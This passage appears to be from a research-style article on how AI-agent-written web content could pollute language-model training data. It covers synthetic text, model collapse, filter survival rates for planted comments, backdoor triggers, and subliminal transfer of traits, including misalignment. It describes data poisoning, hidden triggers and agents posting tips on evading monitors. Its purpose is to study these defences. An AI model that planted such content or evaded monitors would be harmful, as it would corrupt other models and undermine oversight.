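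A smaller share of crawled text can still mean a larger amount, because the total amount of training data has grown. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on about 9.25 trillion tokens of web text and rephrased web text, roughly twice the 4.51 trillion in Olmo 3's mix, even though the share is 30 percentage points lower. Ultra would have trained on less web text in its original wording than Olmo 3 did only if just over half of the 9.25 trillion tokens were rephrased.

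Olmo 3 and its predecessor, OLMo 2, come from the same developer, so comparing them avoids differences between developers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model trained on a given text, reproduces the data figures for OLMo 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens from all sources. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens from web pages alone, so the amount of crawled text must have risen.

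At 32 billion parameters, however, Olmo 3 may have trained on less crawled text than OLMo 2. OLMo 2 trained on 6 trillion tokens, going through its data mix one and a half times. Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion, of which about 4.2 trillion were web text. That is less web text than OLMo 2 used, unless the web supplied less than 70% of OLMo 2's tokens. Part of the drop would come from less repetition, which doesn't mean that the data contained fewer distinct pages.

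People who say that training now relies less on the web may also be thinking of computing power. Developers use a growing part of it for reinforcement learning, so the web's share of the total can fall even if pretraining doesn't change. The Allen Institute improved one version of Olmo 3 by continuing its reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 graphics processors. This added about 4,700 processor-days to the roughly 41,000 used for the main stage of pretraining. The extra training removed none of the web text that had already shaped the model. Whether it weakened that text's influence depends on training dynamics, which shares of tokens and computing power don't measure.

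### From open recipes to closed models

Web text probably makes up a smaller share of closed models' training data than of the open recipes. A developer that plans to release its data has reason to build on public text, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI report also using private collections and user data. They can also afford to generate more synthetic text than the Allen Institute can. Developers that release a model's weights don't always release its recipe. For example, Maynard cites a total of about 15 trillion visual and text tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but that figure doesn't separate text from images, or web text from other text.

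Still, the web's share would have to be very small for the amount of crawled text to be small. A closed model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the bottom of its size band, would have less crawled text than Olmo 3's mix only if the web supplied under 45% of the total. At 30 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 15%. A share that low is possible, but the summaries give no evidence of it, and two of the four companies name Common Crawl as a source in addition to running their own crawlers. The crawlers are limited evidence of how much web text the companies train on, because downloading pages costs little compared with training on them, so a company might collect far more than it uses.

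The open recipes are least informative about recent pages, the ones agents could have written. The newest Common Crawl snapshot NVIDIA lists for *Nemotron 3 Nano* dates from June 2025, seven months before Moltbook opened. GPT-6 Astra's crawl period runs to May 2026. If its crawled text were spread evenly over the 13 years since March 2013, pages collected after Moltbook opened would make up about 3% of it. The real figure could be higher, because a model needs recent pages to know about recent events. Exposure depends on how much of that newest text a developer keeps. A developer that halved its use of the web by dropping pages from the 2010s could still train on every post an agent has written.

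## Can synthetic text replace the web as a source of knowledge and variety?

If developers could train a good model on synthetic text alone, they could stop crawling the web. A polluted page would then reach the new model mainly through the generator, the model that writes the synthetic text. The open recipes don't use synthetic text alone, and much of the synthetic text in them is rewritten web pages.

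### What a generator cannot invent

A generator can explain and recombine what it learned in training, but it can't supply facts it never learned. *It's All Training* (2026), Pleias's paper on its synthetic dataset SYNTH, points out that no number of articles about elephants will teach a model about giraffes. Recent events are the clearest case, because a generator's training data ends before they happen. Pleias built SYNTH mainly from a snapshot of Wikipedia, then added a small set of other documents, some of which cover events and AI research from after the snapshot.

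Variety is harder to define than facts, but generators visibly lack it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used several small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2's openings varied far more, and models trained on its text scored higher, even though only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample contained a complete solution. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the higher scores to variety, but SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting exercises, which may also have helped.

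The web also covers languages and small subjects that a developer wouldn't think to request. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) counted words in different training sets and found that Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and that synthetic text had a slightly narrower one. Words that were rare in training, such as the Danish "hvor" and the Turkish "dön", caused larger errors in testing.

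A crawl broad enough to pick up obscure knowledge from little-used sites like DseWiki will also pick up the polluting text that agents write there.

### Web text against synthetic text

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared web text and synthetic text by training more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters and training sets of up to 200 billion tokens. The web text was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl. They used a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to generate three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear, Wikipedia-like style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text it had not trained on, across a wide range of English sources.

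Models trained only on synthetic rewrites of web pages did about as well as those trained on Common Crawl, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. Mixtures of synthetic and web text worked much better. At the larger data budgets, a model trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone.

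A finer search for the best mixture used about 400 of the models. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share of synthetic text was consistently about 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in the smaller runs. The search included shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so the 30% figure is partly an interpolation, although mixtures with 33% synthetic text also did well in the main experiment.

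To estimate what would happen with more data, the researchers fitted a curve to the results for models with a billion parameters:

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted numbers. As $D$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the loss approaches $E$. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%. When extended to 8 trillion tokens, the curves still showed no significant advantage for purely rewritten text over web text.

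The longer extrapolations conflict. A fit that varied both model size and data gave Common Crawl the highest loss floor, which implies that Wikipedia-style rewrites alone would eventually overtake it. But a fit that varied only model size, with 50 billion tokens of data, implied that models trained purely on rewrites would fall behind as they grew. Frontier models are far larger than anything in the study, so neither prediction deserves much weight at that scale.

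Because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, their results are stronger evidence against full replacement than for the size of the speed-up. Synthetic text alone failed to beat even this rather poor web text, and a developer that already filters its crawl carefully may gain less from adding rewrites. A better generator might have improved the synthetic text, but a larger one would not necessarily have done so. Text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was no better for training than text from the 8-billion-parameter version.

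Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, partly contest this result. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, scored 13.77. They then tried four formats for rewriting web pages, training first on the rewritten text alone and then on an equal mix of rewritten and high-quality web text.

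| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mathematics problems beat DCLM without any original web text. Adding web text improved that score by 0.11, less than the variation between repeated runs. The other three formats did no better than DCLM on their own, but they improved by one to two points when mixed with web text. When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, scores peaked at 60–80%, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend.

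Much of the disagreement over the best share probably comes from how models are tested. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts many kinds of ordinary text, whereas benchmarks consist largely of questions, which synthetic formats resemble. The table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.72 points over DCLM. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses a plausible continuation of an everyday situation, the table format scored 7.66 and DCLM scored 9.25. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding web text mostly raised scores on tests of this kind. A developer who judges a mix by benchmarks alone could therefore underestimate how much web text a general model needs.

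If these shares held at 20 trillion tokens, the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training set, a 30% synthetic share would leave room for 14 trillion tokens of original text. A share of 80% would leave 4 trillion, slightly less than the web text in Olmo 3's mix. The synthetic part would also come from web pages, as it did in both studies. (How much of a page's content survives rewriting is a separate matter.)

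### Attempts to do without the web

Microsoft's Phi models were an early attempt to train mainly on synthetic text. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model released in 2023, learned mostly from synthetic textbooks and scored as well as much larger models, but Microsoft brought curated web text back in later versions. According to Kang and colleagues, the 2024 Phi-4 technical report argues that synthetic textbooks particularly improve reasoning when adding more web text brings diminishing returns. The report also acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up answers. This trade-off makes sense because a generator can produce any number of worked examples of an argument, but repetition won't correct facts it has wrong or supply facts it never learned.

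BeyondWeb, a method from DatologyAI, has some of the most impressive results for synthetic text. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) compares it with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the BeyondWeb mix averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama. The BeyondWeb model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the RedPajama model's score at 180 billion, a 7.7-fold speed-up. A 3-billion-parameter BeyondWeb model scored 60.8%, higher than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia, a dataset of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories.

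DatologyAI made BeyondWeb by rewriting high-quality web pages selected from DCLM. Its comparisons between synthetic datasets used a mix of 40% synthetic text and 60% ordinary web text. The better selection of pages probably explains part of BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama. A smaller test controlled for this by rewriting high-quality pages already in the mix. This raised the average score to 49.2%, from 45.5% for training on the original pages twice. Rewriting therefore seems to make a page more useful to a model. However, DatologyAI sells this service. Its results also show the value of adding rewritten text to web text, which Kang and colleagues also recommend.

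Pleias removed general web pages from the training set. Its Baguettotron models train only on SYNTH, which has almost 80 billion tokens according to the new paper, slightly less than the round figure Langlais gave earlier. SYNTH draws mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, which Pleias split into passages totaling about 80 million tokens. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote questions about each passage 100 times, and a second fine-tuned model wrote the answers and the reasoning behind them. Other parts of the pipeline added arithmetic, creative writing and editing exercises. On average, each token of source text produced about a thousand tokens of training text.

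The main Baguettotron model has about 600 million parameters, and the largest has 13.2 billion, with about 1 billion active per token. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 158 billion tokens, against roughly 36 trillion for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size. It trailed Qwen by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 on open-ended ones. Pleias also trained two otherwise identical models, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs. Even after some extra training to answer questions, both scored 11 to 17 points below Baguettotron. That is strong evidence for the rewriting method. But Wikipedia and educational PDFs are much narrower than a general crawl, so the result is little help in judging whether SYNTH could replace one.

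Two other results suggest that it couldn't. In a comparison of datasets by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.03 against DCLM's 13.77, though the tests may not suit SYNTH's question-and-answer format. Pleias asked its largest model about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the source set. The model declined to answer on 67% of them, compared with 20% for subjects inside the set. When it answered, its precision, the fraction of checkable claims that the Wikipedia article supported, fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model with about the same number of active parameters, declined on 7% and had a precision of 81%.

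Declining to answer is better than making something up, and a small model for a narrow job may not need the missing facts. Pleias, for example, reports that it made a useful telecommunications model by fine-tuning Baguettotron on text generated from Wikipedia articles and technical standards. For a general model, though, the paper acknowledges that the Wikipedia articles set "a hard ceiling on parametric knowledge", the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The articles are also weighted towards subjects that interest English-speaking Wikipedia editors, even though about a fifth of SYNTH is in other languages. And the models that generated SYNTH, including Gemma 3, are general language models trained on much larger collections of text, so even Baguettotron isn't fully independent of the web.

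Some researchers have tried training data that no language model wrote. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a first training stage on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The patterns contain no language, so a polluted web can't affect them. The paper reports that models trained this way later predicted ordinary text up to 6% better and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage over natural language when they held total computing power constant. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text available, repeating that text led to a lower loss than adding any of their four kinds of synthetic data. Both papers still train models on natural language afterwards, and models are expected to learn meaning from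 that language, according to the cellular automata paper.

### Model collapse

Repeatedly training on synthetic text also risks model collapse, in which models get worse over successive generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes two phases. Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output narrows until it looks little like that data.

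The loss of rare content follows from sampling. Suppose that a fact appears in a fraction $q$ of all documents and that a generator reproduces the original frequencies perfectly. The chance that the fact is missing from a sample of $M$ documents is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}.$$

A fact expected to appear once in the sample ($qM = 1$) is missing about 37% of the time. When it is missing, a model trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can any model trained on that model's output. Common facts survive because they appear many times. Real generators also make errors and tend to favour likely wording, so facts can disappear faster than in this calculation.

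Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

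Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the worst results come from throwing the original data away. They trained a series of small language models and found that the error rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. Replacing the original text with ever larger amounts of synthetic text still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the extra volume doesn't explain the result.

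They also proved a version of this for linear models, a simple kind of statistical model. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the new text is a shrinking part of the whole, and generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first. The total can't exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

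times the error of the first generation, no matter how many follow.

The text experiment is better evidence that models stay fluent than that they keep rare knowledge. Its "original" data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so it contained few obscure facts for a model to lose. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major features, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

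Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight different definitions of collapse in the literature. It argues that developers can readily avoid several of the catastrophic kinds, partly because in practice they don't delete their old data, but that the threat to rare content is real. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so the two papers aren't independent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that performance on rare subjects deteriorates early. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the main danger is models becoming narrow, with less-used languages and dialects suffering most.

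Researchers haven't settled how much human text a developer must keep. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares aren't enough and that developers need more than earlier work implied. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can still leave the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Kang and colleagues, however, saw no deterioration from rewritten web text in a single generation, although their results with textbook-style synthetic text resembled the predictions of collapse. Rewriting presumably does better because each new document starts from a real one.

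The remedy for model collapse is human text, which can be ten years old, so developers don't need to keep collecting new web pages for this purpose.

### Freezing the crawl

A developer could therefore stop adding web pages from after a certain date, keep training on the older archive, and let the model search the web for newer facts. Shumailov and colleagues describe a "first mover advantage" for those who hold text collected before language models came into wide use. Because a freeze limits web text by date instead of by share, a developer could keep web text at half of its training mix and still avoid nearly everything that agents have written.

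How much of the web a developer would lose depends on the cutoff date. Avoiding most machine-written text would require a cutoff before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would already exclude nearly four years of pages. A cutoff at the end of 2025, just before Moltbook opened, would avoid only the known large-scale posting by agents. It would exclude less than a year of pages today, but that loss would grow with every later model. It also wouldn't remove text from any agents that posted unnoticed before then.

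Relying on a frozen archive of web text has more pressing drawbacks than a shortage of old text. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is about 15 times what Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on, though the estimate allows for repeated use of the same text, and a single developer's archive would hold only part of the stock. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. A frozen archive would make that limit firmer because it would gain no new human writing. Developers could stretch the archive by repeating or rewriting pages. In DatologyAI's test, training on 10 billion tokens twice gave an average score only 0.7 points lower than training on 20 billion different tokens.

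The larger problem is that the model's knowledge would become increasingly out of date. Pleias's test on unfamiliar subjects gives a rough idea of the effect. Baguettotron recognised many of the gaps in its knowledge, but it still tried to answer on a third of the subjects, with much lower precision. A model with search could look those subjects up if it recognised the gap. It would have more trouble with changes that gave it no cue to search, such as a new meaning of a familiar word or a programming library that now works differently. Searching also takes time and computing power for every answer.

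Search would also expose the model to the polluted web after training. An agent's page could still mislead the model while it answered a question, and instructions on the page might affect what it did next. But reading a page in a search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the page couldn't implant a hidden trigger or a lasting false belief. This is a considerable improvement for the harms that depend on training, provided that the developer applies the same cutoff date to its other sources. Otherwise, a generator trained on newer web pages could carry their content into the synthetic text.

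OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI haven't frozen their web crawls, which continued into mid-2026. Every model has a cut-off, so Google's and NVIDIA's earlier ones would amount to a freeze only if the companies kept the same dates for their next models. Pleias comes closest to a freeze by using a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia for SYNTH, but it also added newer documents by hand.

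## How much of a polluted page survives filtering and rewriting?

If filtering and rewriting removed everything harmful from web pages, developers could turn those pages into synthetic text without passing on the pollution.

Suppose an agent leaves a false claim in the comments under a blog post about saving energy: "just unplug ur fridge for an hour every nite, cuts the electric in HALF, did it for years". A crawler downloads the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction program strips out menus and formatting and keeps what looks like the main text, which may or may not include the comments. Filters then discard pages that resemble spam, use the wrong language or score badly for quality. The developer can add the remaining pages to the training set as they are, have a model rephrase them, or do both.

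### How often a comment gets through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They simulated the posting because comments on real websites could have harmed the people who use them. They looked for comment sections in pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and, in the archived copies, replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through extraction and filtering tools from Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3.

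| Stage | Fraction that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage is a fraction of what passed the stage before. The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain gives

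$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

If someone commented on every page that has a comment section, about 0.13% of all crawled pages would reach the training set with the comment in them. Graf and colleagues note that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison probably understates how much the comments would matter, because the 0.13% is a fraction of all crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a fraction of the finished collection.

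A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of getting through (0.719 × 0.055). The 0.13% figure is lower because it counts pages without a comment section as failures, and most crawled pages don't have one. An attacker who wanted 250 polluted documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random, but only about 6,300 pages known to have comment sections. OpenAI's agents made more than twice that many edits to DseWiki, although those were all on one site.

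The filters don't check whether a comment is true. In one example, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter easily. The wording of a comment doesn't seem to matter much either. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier attempts had survived, the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score the whole page and a few dozen words rarely change the score, so a false comment under a good article can pass because the article is good.

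A page that agents wrote entirely has no such cover, so the 4% may not apply to Moltbook or an overrun wiki. Where the text appears also matters. Graf and colleagues tried the same analysis on automated adverts, another way to put words on someone else's page, and found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots. Those adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

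The estimate could be too high, because some comment sections may not accept comments from strangers. In a larger count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found forms that worked without an account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages, about 23%. If all the other sections were closed to agents, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. But agents can open accounts, so the figure is probably between the two. The simulation also left out moderators and the anti-spam software that many sites run.

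For frontier models the estimate could instead be too low. The English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, but OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training text as multilingual, with substantial coverage of official EU languages. Without a language filter, a comment's chance of getting through would be nearly 10%, if pages in other languages passed the remaining filters at the same rate as English pages. Both figures depend on one open set of filters, and frontier developers may use stricter ones or treat comments differently from the main text.

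### What rewriting keeps

To rephrase a page, a developer's software splits it into passages and gives each one to a language model with an instruction, such as to write in an encyclopedic style or to produce questions and answers. The model's output becomes a new training document. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* contrasts this with asking a model to write from memory, which takes a large, expensive model because the facts have to come from the model. In rephrasing, they come from the page, so a small model is enough. DatologyAI found little benefit in using a rephrasing model with more than three billion parameters. A small model costs less to run but is also less likely to recognise a false claim.

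A model asked for encyclopedic prose might turn the fridge comment into "Unplugging a refrigerator for one hour each night reduces its electricity consumption by half." A model asked for a question and answer might write a question about how a household can halve its refrigerator's power use and give the same advice as the answer. Both versions change almost all the wording but keep the false claim. The claim may even be more convincing, because the model has removed the bad spelling and the words "did it for years", which showed it was one person's anecdote.

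Graf and colleagues tested how often planted comments survive rewriting, using pages that had already passed every filter. They planted four kinds of text, three of which included a trigger, a meaningless string of four letters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in high-quality English like Wikipedia's. They checked what was left using exact text matching for some items and GPT-4.1 as a judge for others.

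| Planted text | Pages | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, followed by an unsafe answer | 300 | The unsafe answer | 70.0% |
| | | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A question with a trigger, followed by 256 random characters | 257 | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
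| A question with a trigger, followed by the same question word for word | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly everything that depended on exact characters but kept about two thirds of what depended on meaning. The question-and-answer layout of the planted comparisons survived in 34.3% of pages, less often than the claims themselves.

Rewriting gives the least protection against false or slanted beliefs. The planted claims were comparisons, such as that Boeing's aircraft are better than Airbus's, and nothing obvious would lead a paraphrasing model to reject an opinion like that. The model might correct or drop a cruder falsehood more often, but it was prompted only to paraphrase, not to check facts.

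**Hidden triggers** become much less effective, because the trigger survived in only 6.7% of the pages. Other triggers survived no more often. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often, since paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. Some unsafe answers remain after their triggers are gone. A later model could learn to give such answers to anyone, not only to people who know the trigger, which would be harmful but much easier for the developer to notice in testing.

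The test didn't include text that could change what a model learns about how AI systems behave. Tips from AI agents on evading monitors are written in ordinary prose and are often the subject of a whole page, so they would probably survive at least as well as a single planted sentence. A paraphrasing model might refuse to repeat them, but GPT-4o-mini kept 70% of the unsafe answers.

Rewriting is most effective against quality loss caused by garbled or repetitive text. It can do little about sameness because it replaces the varied wording of many human writers with that of one model.

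These rates can go into the formula for the polluted share from the opening section. In the example there, cutting crawled text from 80% to 40% of the mix halved the polluted share, from 0.08% to 0.04%, because clean text filled the gap. Suppose instead that rewritten web pages fill it, and that they carry false claims at 65.3% of the crawled text's rate of 0.1%. The polluted share is then

$$0.4 \times 0.1\% + 0.4 \times 0.0653\% \approx 0.066\%.$$

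Halving the crawled text would reduce this kind of pollution by only about a sixth. For triggers, with 6.7% in place of 65.3%, the result is about 0.043%, nearly as good as clean text. (The calculation treats the survival rate for pages as if it applied to tokens, and assumes that the rest of the mix is clean.)

Rewriting can increase the number of polluted documents. NVIDIA used five rewriting prompts for Nemotron 3 Nano. If each kept a planted claim 65.3% of the time, one polluted page would yield an average of 3.3 polluted rewrites, plus the original if the developer kept it.

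Rewriting can also rescue pages that a filter would have removed. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* describes REWIRE, a method that improves medium-quality documents instead of discarding them. For a developer that uses it, Graf and colleagues' 47.1% pass rate at the quality filter would understate how many pages get through. DatologyAI, which sells rephrasing, calls it the dominant way to make synthetic pretraining text. The company says the developers of several models, including GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5, report using rephrasing or gaining from it.

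### What the generator learned earlier

The model that generates synthetic data could have trained on polluted text, even if every page in its prompt were clean. OpenAI made synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra with its own models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used unnamed internal and third-party models, partly to cover subjects, languages and formats where specialised data is scarce. Each of those models had its own training data, crawl and filters.

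A generator can repeat a claim from a single polluted page if that page is in its prompt. Otherwise, it must have learned the claim in training. A model trained on trillions of tokens is unlikely to reproduce one comment about fridges, but it could well repeat a claim that appeared on thousands of pages. Small models that Graf and colleagues trained on the planted comparisons came to favour the promoted brand, so a generator could learn this kind of slant too.

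Once a generator has learned a false claim, it can reproduce the claim in stories, exam questions and translations that don't link back to the original page, so leaving that page out of the next crawl wouldn't help. The risk is probably greatest where little other text contradicts the claim. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with few pages, and OpenAI uses synthetic text to fill gaps that include languages with little data.

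A developer can at least search the generator's output for known falsehoods and dangerous advice. That wouldn't help if a trait passed from one model to another through text unrelated to the trait.

### Traits in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through filtered data that never mentions it. They later published the full results in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke the required number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time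 afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

Harmful traits passed between models too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misaligned in many other ways, and had it answer school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student model trained on those solutions gave misaligned answers, some recommending murder, to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teacher models.

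Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same parameters. The reasoning is short if the student learns by reducing its squared error. Let a small training step change the teacher's parameters by $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. A student that imitates the new output moves its own parameters in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

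$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \geq 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers also tends to move the student towards whatever else the teacher learned. If the two models start from different parameters, their matrices differ, so the product could be negative. The theorem covers only a single small step, while real training takes many.

The first experiments fitted this account. GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass its preferences to Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. Among pairs of different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed them on, and those two probably share a starting point. According to *Nature*, the two models need the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one.

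Later tests have weakened the condition but not removed it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose starting parameters, training data and architecture they could vary separately. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
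|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), but the effect was much smaller without one. The medians also exclude the runs that failed to beat the controls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found weak transfer between different base models.

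Tang and colleagues found much less of a barrier when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers do train some models this way, but ordinary synthetic text contains only the words the generator chose, not the probabilities behind them.

It is harder to judge whether subliminal learning would matter in pretraining. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and often when they changed the instructions that precede a question. Feng and colleagues agree that full training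 suppresses the effect on small datasets. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA addition did so 87% of the time. But they also found that full training could transmit the preference with far more data. Pretraining adjusts every parameter and uses far more text than any of these experiments, though only some of that text would come from a single model.

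A teacher model can pass on more complex traits than liking an animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A generator with a hidden trigger could therefore pass on part of the triggered behavior, even though rewriting would delete the trigger from a web page. However, the student in this test learned from the teacher's probabilities for likely next tokens, which gave it more information than the numbers alone.

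Rephrasing by an unrelated model may be a partial defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal, presumably because the signal depends on the exact tokens the teacher chose. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a slant in ordinary-language fine-tuning text could pass between model families and survive paraphrasing. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of meaning left in the text, which readers can often spot. That would fit the rewriting test, where meaning survived much better than exact wording.

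### What Astra could inherit

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so Astra did not start from the trained parameters of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. Subliminal learning is strongest when the model that generates the text and the model trained on it started from the same parameters, which is probably not the case here. Evidence from small models suggests that a hidden trait in text generated by the earlier models would reach Astra weakly, if at all.

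The statement doesn't apply to anything the generators wrote openly. If GPT-5.5 had learned a false claim and repeated it in a synthetic textbook, Astra could learn the claim there as it would from a web page. Developers would have to check the text to catch such claims, whatever the two models have in common.

A new set of parameters also doesn't completely rule out subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues suggest that traits could pass between different models if one had first learned to imitate the other, which is common practice in the industry. A model trained on a lot of text from its predecessors might resemble them closely enough for this to happen. This is a conjecture, and experiments on small models are weak evidence either way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and transfer between different models to future work.

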